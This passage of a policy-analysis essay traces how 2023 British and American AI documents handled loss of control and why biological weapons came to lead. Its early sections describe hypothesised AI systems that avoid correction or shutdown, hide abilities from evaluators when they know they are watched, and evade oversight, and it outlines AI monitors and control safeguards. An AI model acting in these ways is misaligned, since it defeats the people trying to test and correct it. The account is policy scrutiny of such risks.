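Officials ended the section by calling loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". In context, the phrase refers to catastrophic cases in which AI systems are given or gain control of something like military or financial systems. Officials were more confident about the milder problem of organisations relying on systems that do harm.

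Similar caveats appear throughout the section. Officials mentioned dispute or scepticism about once every 170 words (seven times in about 1,210 words), compared with once in about 390 words on biology. Much of the difference reflects real disagreement among AI researchers. But officials admitted that no study had shown whether chatbots gave people more help with biological weapons than a web search did. The hedging is a better guide to how vigorously experts argued about each danger than to how strong the evidence was.

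### A long section in Annex A and nothing in Annex B

Annex A gave loss of control about 890 words, in a section on existential risk. The UK government's scientists described three ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe:

- **Misalignment:** a system that improves itself pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or shutdown.
- **Single point of failure:** one company gets so far ahead that its model runs several essential systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
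- **Overreliance:** people give AI more and more control over things they need, until they depend on systems they do not fully understand.

Only the first requires a system that resists people. In the second, ordinary competition between companies would be enough to create the danger.

The scientists also listed abilities that would make such outcomes more likely, including self-replication, cooperation with other AI systems, and awareness of being tested. In one of the five scenarios for 2030, a company releases a system that seems able to do almost any intellectual task. It passes the agreed checks, but the evaluators cannot tell whether it is hiding something because it knows they are watching. Neither American text explicitly asked anyone to test for this kind of concealment.

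Experts disagreed about whether developers could build a reliable off switch, partly because nobody knew whether future models would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown. They also disagreed about whether the dangerous abilities would arise by themselves during training or only if people designed them. The answer matters for law because a government can forbid a deliberate design more easily than an ability nobody planned.

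The scientists concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts thought such a threat very unlikely. The scientists gave no probability, and many improbable events can't be ruled out either. They suggested precautions, including a duty to report the training of large models. Biden imposed such a duty five days later.

Annex B, the assessment that drew on intelligence, doesn't discuss loss of control. The UK government came closest when it remarked that the unpredictability of AI systems could create risks nobody had anticipated. Officials looked only as far as 2025 and expected AI to amplify existing risks more than it created new ones, which explains much of the omission. They also organised much of the assessment around "threat actors", people who intend harm, so damage that an AI system causes without anyone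 intending it doesn't fit easily into the analysis.

### "Issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration

The governments at Bletchley agreed that substantial risks might arise from intentional misuse "or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They then expressed special concern about both kinds of risk in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Control is therefore a more basic category in the Declaration than biology, which is only one example of a field where misuse or control problems might occur.

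The phrase is cautious. "Issues" could mean anything from a chatbot that misreads an instruction to a system that nobody can switch off, and "unintended" leaves out systems deliberately built to escape control. But "alignment with human intent" is a term from technical research, and it had not appeared before in a text that both the United States and China accepted. The governments also wrote that the most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which includes accidents as well as attacks.

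In a discussion of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about the most extreme AI risks, one such reader graded the wording "maybe B+". The reader noted that it stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover, but thought the number and importance of the signatories were very good.

Control comes up again in the seventh paragraph of the UK government's published text, where the governments encourage developers to be open about their plans for preventing "misuse and issues of control". This is the closest the Declaration comes to asking anything of companies on the subject, and it is not binding.

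### The roundtable that raised a pause

Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the summit's discussion of loss of control. According to the UK government's summary, her group found the systems of 2023 relatively easy to control, because they needed people to prompt them and usually failed at long plans. The group thought it was "unclear whether we could ever develop systems" that would substantially evade human oversight. The summary then repeats, almost word for word, Annex A's sentence about insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat, so that sentence is poor evidence that the delegates reached the same view independently.

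Yet the group raised a stronger measure than any in the summary of the roundtable on misuse. It thought governments might consider greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, or "potentially even a pause", while researchers worked on safety. The labs had ignored the Future of Life Institute's March call for a pause, but the idea now appeared in a document that the British government published as chair of the summit. Officials stated that it was not British policy.

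The group hedged heavily. Three consecutive sentences on the subject contain "may", and the group added that any such measure would depend on whether governments could stop bad actors from getting round it. By contrast, François-Philippe Champagne's group called for "global and decisive action now" on misuse, but asked mainly for research, safeguards and testing.

There is a case for a pause, the most drastic remedy, as a response to loss of control, the most disputed danger. If a mistake could be permanent, waiting for proof is risky, and a pause would give researchers time to find out whether the danger is real. The case against is that a pause would certainly have drawbacks, including delays to useful products, and might let careless developers catch up. The group did not settle the question or say what would trigger a pause.

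Scientists at another roundtable, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, were blunter. According to the summary, they wanted new kinds of models designed to be safe from the start, with "non-removable off switches".

### From AI Safety to AI Security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The official reason, quoted by the House of Lords Library, was that the new name would "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". "Security" usually suggests criminals and hostile states, so the change could have meant a shift in focus towards misuse.

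But the institute kept working on control, with two teams. The control team designs safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. For example, an AI monitor flags suspicious actions by another system, and a person checks them. The alignment team funds research on training methods that give systems the intended goals. It looks for methods that need little or no human supervision, because people will not be able to check everything a very capable system does.

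The government also paid RAND, whose researchers had studied chatbots and biological attacks, to look at how to respond to a loss of control. In July 2025, nearly two years after Bletchley, officials still had no agreed test for when such an emergency had begun. That month, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on how to define and detect a loss of control, and that developers prepare ways to contain a system quickly.

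Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the subject publicly in his annual speech on threats in October 2025. He spoke of a possible future danger from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", but gave no evidence that it had already arrived. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and that AI might never mean people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. Two years earlier, the assessment that drew on intelligence had left out loss of control.

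According to the House of Lords Library, experts still agreed at the end of 2025 that AI systems could not undermine human control. The Library also quoted the institute's finding that some of the abilities AI systems would need to do so were improving. Britain still had no law specifically for AI, although before winning the 2024 election the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models.

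### Burnham's call in November 2026

Control came first when Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026. His central principle was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for an international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
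2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

Alignment and control have moved to the top of the list, and misuse appears at the end of the last item. The announcement does not mention biological weapons. In October 2023, Sunak had listed chemical and biological weapons first and loss of control last.

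Burnham was responding to advice in a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated the day before. The institute warned that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. It said that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. It had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

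The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains why this worries the institute. AI agents already write code, repair research systems and run experiments, while people mostly set the priorities and judge the results. If better AI does more of the research, and that research produces better AI, progress could become too fast for anyone to measure new abilities and test safeguards in time. Each generation of systems would also have more influence over the next. The institute noted that progress could also slow.

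The institute still gives biological misuse, along with hacking, as an example of what faster progress could bring sooner. In 2023 officials usually presented misuse and loss of control under separate headings, but in this account faster progress makes both worse.

The 2026 warning is still uncertain, but officials no longer treat that uncertainty as a reason to put control last. Burnham has created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027, though he acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. For now, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered to help test their models, so British developers have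 no more legal duty to keep their systems under control than they had in 2023.

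## Who put biology in the documents, and why?

Neither government published a reason for giving biological weapons such prominence in 2023. Journalists, senators and academics have suggested several explanations. Advisers with outside funding may have written their own priority into the policy documents. Officials may have preferred a danger for which they already had agencies and budgets. Alarming demonstrations may have persuaded officials, or AI companies may have encouraged a fear that was good for their business.

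The White House commitments of 21 July 2023 were the first major American text on frontier AI to lead with biology, so explanations that rely on later events can't explain why they did.

### RAND's part in the executive order

Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before moving to RAND, Matheny as chief executive and Alstott as a senior information scientist. In December 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon revealed that RAND staff had helped to shape the executive order. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him about it in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Bordelon had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which other RAND employees raised concerns, including that RAND was carrying the ideas of effective altruism into policy. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many see advanced AI as a threat to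 human survival.

The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter that Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, sent to Matheny on 13 September 2024. Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. Cruz added that Alstott and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4. His main complaint was about speech rather than biology, as he believed Biden wanted to control what AI systems could tell people.

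RAND described its role more modestly. According to Cruz, a spokesperson said at the time that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, a RAND spokesperson said in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. Matheny's earlier acknowledgement concerned RAND as a whole, so it and the 2025 statement can both be true.

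Both sides agree that RAND contributed, but they disagree about how much it wrote. It is also unclear which parts it worked on. Section 4 contains both the duty to report on large models and the tasks on biological weapons, and RAND could have drafted one and had little to do with the other. Nobody has published the drafts, and Alstott's public proposals are the best available guide to what he wanted.

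### Alstott's six proposals

Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. Alstott (2023) made six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, and Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six". The table compares them with section 4 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

| Alstott's proposal | What Biden ordered in section 4 |
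|---|---|
| Operators report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second; Commerce proposes rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Developers above the same threshold report how they protect their models |
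| Independent assessors review these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, check their customers | A screening framework includes customer checks, which bind sellers only through federal research money |
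| Sellers screen every piece above a set length, such as 50 letters | The same framework covers screening, with no length in the order |

Cruz overstated the match. Biden took up five of the six subjects, each in a weaker form, and left out the safe harbour. Even the rule on clusters was looser. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly used for training, so Biden's limit was roughly 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure.

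The shared threshold of 10²⁶ operations is better evidence of influence, because a specific number is less likely to match by chance than a general idea. Alstott described it as several times larger than any existing AI system, which supports the guess that officials set the general threshold just above existing models. But his testimony contains no counterpart to several of the order's most distinctive provisions on biology: the separate threshold for biological models, the National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, and the review by agencies of their own data on pathogens.

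A match also doesn't show who influenced whom. By September the White House had already announced an order was coming. Alstott may have been repeating in public what he had drafted in private, supporting ideas officials already liked, or proposing what many specialists wanted. His two proposals on DNA were the least original of the six, since the health department had recommended screening in 2010.

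Alstott listed bioweapons first among the dangers, ahead of cyberweapons, nuclear weapons and "progressively more general intelligence". Biden's definition of a dangerous model has a similar order, with CBRN weapons first, then cyber attacks, then the evasion of human control. Alstott also told the senators that existing models could already help non-state groups conceive, design and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. RAND's own trial, published four months later, did not support so strong a claim. Alstott noted that the opinions were his own and that the testimony was not a research publication.

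Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, responded to the testimony by saying that Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But the companies had agreed two months earlier to a list of tests with biology at the top. RAND's involvement in section 4 and the shared threshold are good evidence that it helped to shape the reporting rules, but not that it decided which danger took priority.

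### Open Philanthropy's money

Open Philanthropy was a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, financed. It is now called Coefficient Giving. In October 2023, two weeks or so before the order, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described its grants to think tanks that advise the government. RAND received three that year, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion:

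- $5.5 million in April for research on potential risks from advanced AI
- $10 million in May for biosecurity
- $10.5 million in October, which Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) files under AI risk

The October gift came too late to affect the July commitments. Matheny divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China, and a fund for studies of emerging technology. The May grant was for biosecurity and fits the dates better, since it arrived two months before biology reached the top of a White House list.

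Matheny's interest in the subject predated the three grants, though. He had warned senators about AI and biological weapons on 8 March. Years earlier he had worked at the Center for Biosecurity and co-founded two biotechnology companies, according to CNAS's *Dr. Jason Matheny*. Open Philanthropy had also supported his work before, with $55 million for the launch of CSET, the Georgetown research centre he founded in 2019. Because he already shared the foundation's concerns, its funding could have given him a larger voice without changing his mind.

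Critics of Open Philanthropy mostly accused it of pushing Washington towards fears of an AI apocalypse. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called its focus "almost like a caricature" of the harms people were experiencing. If the foundation had dictated the executive order, loss of control would probably have received more than its 20 words. But the foundation also had a long-standing programme on biosecurity and pandemics, which it grouped with AI under "global catastrophic risks". Its grantees were unusually well placed to connect the two.

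RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that the year's grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations about long-term AI dangers, and that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis or conclusions. He said analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. On 19 April, Alstott had emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. He wrote that it was not a RAND report and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Hiday said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished. RAND later told Fox News that it does not approach AI mainly as an existential threat, and that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants talented young people to enter public service.

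Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the foundation funded many people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He denied that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees.

RAND's January 2024 trial supports these denials up to a point, since an organisation that existed to spread alarm would hardly have published it. But Bordelon told Schreckinger that funders can have influence without dictating conclusions, by paying many think tanks to study the same question. The think tanks then treat that question as the most important one, and people who doubt this hesitate to say so in public because they may want a grant. A trial that finds no effect does not rebut this argument, because the funder has still influenced which danger the researchers examined.

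### The Horizon fellows

Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators who were helping Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity. The fellow in Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

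Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because the fellows' backers had ties to AI companies that could gain from new laws. David Skaggs, a former board chairman of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Levine said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to offices of its choosing. He said Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from the foundation. In an August 2022 document found by the reporters, Open Philanthropy stated that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global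 catastrophic risks. It also promised to value "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview.

Blumenthal's and Heinrich's offices said the senators made their own decisions. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy and worked mainly on the biotechnology commission Young served on.

The Horizon fellows may have influenced which experts senators met and which questions they asked. But the White House negotiated the July commitments and issued the order, and no public evidence connects a fellow with the biological passages in either. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, Cruz asked four agencies in his first inquiry, in July 2024, whether outside groups were paying the staff who carried out the order. Those staff could have affected how agencies applied the order, but Biden had already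 signed it, so the inquiry doesn't cover who influenced its text.

### The documents released in 2026

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) uses records from a freedom of information request. It reports that Matheny, while working at the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET and asked him to help with AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

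Buchanan replied that throughout his career he had worked to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe, secure and trustworthy. He called it an honour to take leave from his professorship to pursue those aims in the White House. He said he had scrupulously followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

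The records confirm that Matheny brought a colleague into government. The Washington Examiner linked Buchanan to the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, but not to anything on biology. It also cautioned that his and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean that donors had dictated their views.

Matheny had openly encouraged such careers. In a 2017 speech he told effective altruists that even fairly junior people in government could "wield incredible influence", and that they could also have influence from think tanks and contractors. The speech shows that he wanted to shape policy, as most people who found or run think tanks do.

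By September 2026 the argument over these connections had become a political slogan. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quoted a Pentagon post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism" and reported that opponents of regulation were attacking effective altruism to discredit wider anxiety about AI. Neither the slogan nor the 2026 records show who chose the order of the dangers in 2023.

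### Agencies that already existed

Biden could assign tasks on biological weapons because the government already employed people to do them. The health department had guidance on DNA screening, and the order told officials to build on existing guidance. Homeland Security already worked on weapons of mass destruction. Biden had issued a national biodefence strategy in October 2022, and by the time he signed the order, the White House had a pandemic preparedness office, which would receive two of the new reports.

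On 18 July 2023 Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced two bills on AI and biological threats. According to *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Office of Senator Markey, 2023), the health department's preparedness chief, an existing post, would assess the risks. Budd said in a statement from his office that the government must not be "caught flat-footed". The bills came three days before the White House commitments and a week before Amodei testified, so concern about AI and biology already had support from both parties in Congress.

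Britain had an even clearer precedent in its new biological security strategy, which Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, announced on 12 June 2023, five days after the government said it would host an AI summit. In *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023*, Dowden (2023) promised that the country would be resilient to pandemics, accidents and biological weapons by 2030. The government allocated £1.5 billion a year to this work, according to a response by CSER and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. By comparison, the new AI taskforce began with £100 million in total. The Stack's *Far from watertight* reported that the strategy cited a 2022 paper whose list of risks included the irresponsible use of AI in biology. British biosecurity officials had therefore seen a link between AI and biological risk before the taskforce published anything.

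Unlike biological weapons, loss of control was not in any agency's budget or covered by any treaty, and officials could not look up how their predecessors had handled it. This helps to explain why the order contains six tasks on biological and related weapons and none on misalignment. The coronavirus pandemic probably also contributed to the focus on biology, because ministers and senators had just lived through the kind of disaster that a biological weapon might cause.

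But institutional fit cannot explain why biology came ahead of cyber attacks. Both governments also had large cybersecurity agencies, extensive laws against hacking and better evidence that criminals were already using AI. Nor does it do much to explain the timing. The same biosecurity offices existed in October 2022, when the White House published its AI Bill of Rights without mentioning weapons, and in March 2023, when British ministers gave biosecurity a few words in a long white paper. Something else must have drawn attention to biology between the spring and July.

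### Briefings that spring and summer

Several events in 2023 put biology in the documents. In March OpenAI published its tests of GPT-4, and that spring Casagrande took a box of test tubes to the White House grounds. The results of the MIT classroom exercise came out in June, and by late July Anthropic had privately briefed officials on its study.

These events were timely and relevant, and the box brought to the White House gave officials something to look at. The risk that an AI system would refuse to be switched off had no comparable physical demonstration. When the companies agreed to their list of tests in July, biology was at the top, and Anthropic already had a method, a contractor and results in that area.

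This explanation is weakened by the fact that nobody has shown which briefing changed which sentence. Officials who asked to hear about AI and pandemics may already have been worried. They also saw limited evidence. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Gryphon had spent more than 150 hours testing Claude, but Anthropic would not discuss the findings further. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team later ran controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. But nobody had published such a comparison when officials wrote the 2023 texts.

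### Did the companies gain from the fear?

A developer cannot monitor or ban the users of a model it has openly published, so a government worried about biological misuse has a reason to prefer closed models, which OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Semafor reported that by November 2023 people were repeatedly citing bioweapons as a reason for caution about open models.

Raji argued that a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the AI Bill of Rights, saw an agenda to control who could develop language models. Other critics told Bordelon that talk of catastrophe was a deliberate distraction from rules on privacy, bias and copyright, which would cost the companies money sooner. Bordelon himself thought most of the people involved sincerely believed in the danger.

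Personal ties among Open Philanthropy, RAND and Anthropic were close enough to justify the question. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants and recommended its October gift to RAND, also sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, joined the trust that oversees Anthropic in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

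Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that the foundation's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 had paid for safety work and bought no shares. Hiday said RAND had reviewed Matheny's position for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 he transferred his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on their ties to the foundation, but Jack Clark of Anthropic had written in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

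Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones, whose systems are less dangerous. A high threshold would help a start-up that trains small models, as Levine said, but Raji was thinking of companies that were trying to catch up with OpenAI and would have to meet the same requirements with less money.

The 2023 documents gave closed-model companies little of what critics feared they would gain. Meta, the best-known American publisher of open models, signed the July commitments along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Biden imposed no licences and, on open models, only asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on their benefits and risks. His executive order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, so biology did not crowd out the harms that critics cared about. If the companies hoped to use concern about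 biological weapons to restrict open competitors, they had not succeeded by the end of the year.

Biosecurity experts independent of the AI companies were divided. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University had interviewed scientists from the old American and Soviet weapons programmes. She told Semafor that each stage of making a weapon requires different specialists, whose practical skill an AI model cannot replace. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that virologists could not reliably predict the effect of new coronavirus strains, so an attacker could not know how a new pathogen would behave among people. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists thought that specialised biological models might be riskier than chatbots, but that the physical work would remain very hard.

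Casagrande answered that the models were improving extremely fast, and he later repeated this in his statement to senators. Anthropic had paid his company, which is a reason to want independent tests. But the concern was not limited to the companies, however the companies used it. Kevin Esvelt's classroom exercise at a university had led to a similar warning.

The AI companies kept raising biological misuse as they grew. Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) reported on a joint appeal to Congress in June 2026 for safeguards against bioweapons. The executives would have made that appeal whether they sincerely feared an attack or wanted rules that suited them.

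### Hogarth, Clifford and the British texts

Politico's October article included one sentence on Britain, which said that researchers with links to effective altruism largely dominated the country's work on advanced AI. Sunak's appointments do suggest that he took extreme risks seriously. Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce, had called for a slower race towards "God-like AI" in an April 2023 essay in the Financial Times. His best-known concern was therefore a system beyond human control, but the examples he gave in both of his progress reports were cyber attacks and biology.

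Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak and helped to organise the summit, raised biology in early June, just before the government announced the summit. He told TalkTV that people could already use AI to create recipes for bioweapons or launch large cyber attacks. The September agenda gave the same two examples of misuse in the same order. Clifford may have suggested them, but by then anyone could have taken them from the White House commitments or from Amodei's testimony.

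The companies met Sunak on 24 May, but officials made no public record of any discussion of biology. The companies' influence is easier to trace through contractors. Gryphon worked for both Anthropic and the British taskforce, and RAND helped with both Biden's order and the taskforce's research. Officials in London and Washington therefore got evidence from some of the same people, which may explain why their warnings were similar.

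But this circle did not control what British officials wrote, since Annex B put digital risks first. Neither Sunak nor his advisers have publicly explained why his speech led with chemical and biological weapons instead. A speechwriter who wanted a vivid opening could have made that choice as easily as a biosecurity expert.

### What the dates support

Demonstrations and company briefings fit the timing of US policy best. They took place between February and July 2023, were about biology, and reached the White House before it published a list with biology at the top. Existing institutions explain why biology was easy to turn into tasks and deadlines in October, but they had existed for years without drawing AI policy towards biology.

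RAND's statements changed during the same months. In March, Matheny put biological weapons last of three dangers, and in September Alstott put them first of several. The dates are consistent with three explanations. RAND may have led officials to this view, or its researchers and the White House may have been impressed by the new models and the briefings at the same time. The May biosecurity grant may also have played a part.

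Alstott's testimony, Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust and the October gift all came after July, which weakens any account in which one of them first made biology the leading concern. The timing cannot reveal the companies' motives. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same commercial interest in closed models before, during and after the months in which biology became more prominent, and they would have given the same briefings whether they were frightened, ambitious or both.

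The early drafts of the July commitments would probably be better evidence than any of this. They might show whether the White House or a company first wrote "bio" into the promise to test, and whether anyone proposed a different order. Neither the White House nor the seven companies have published them.
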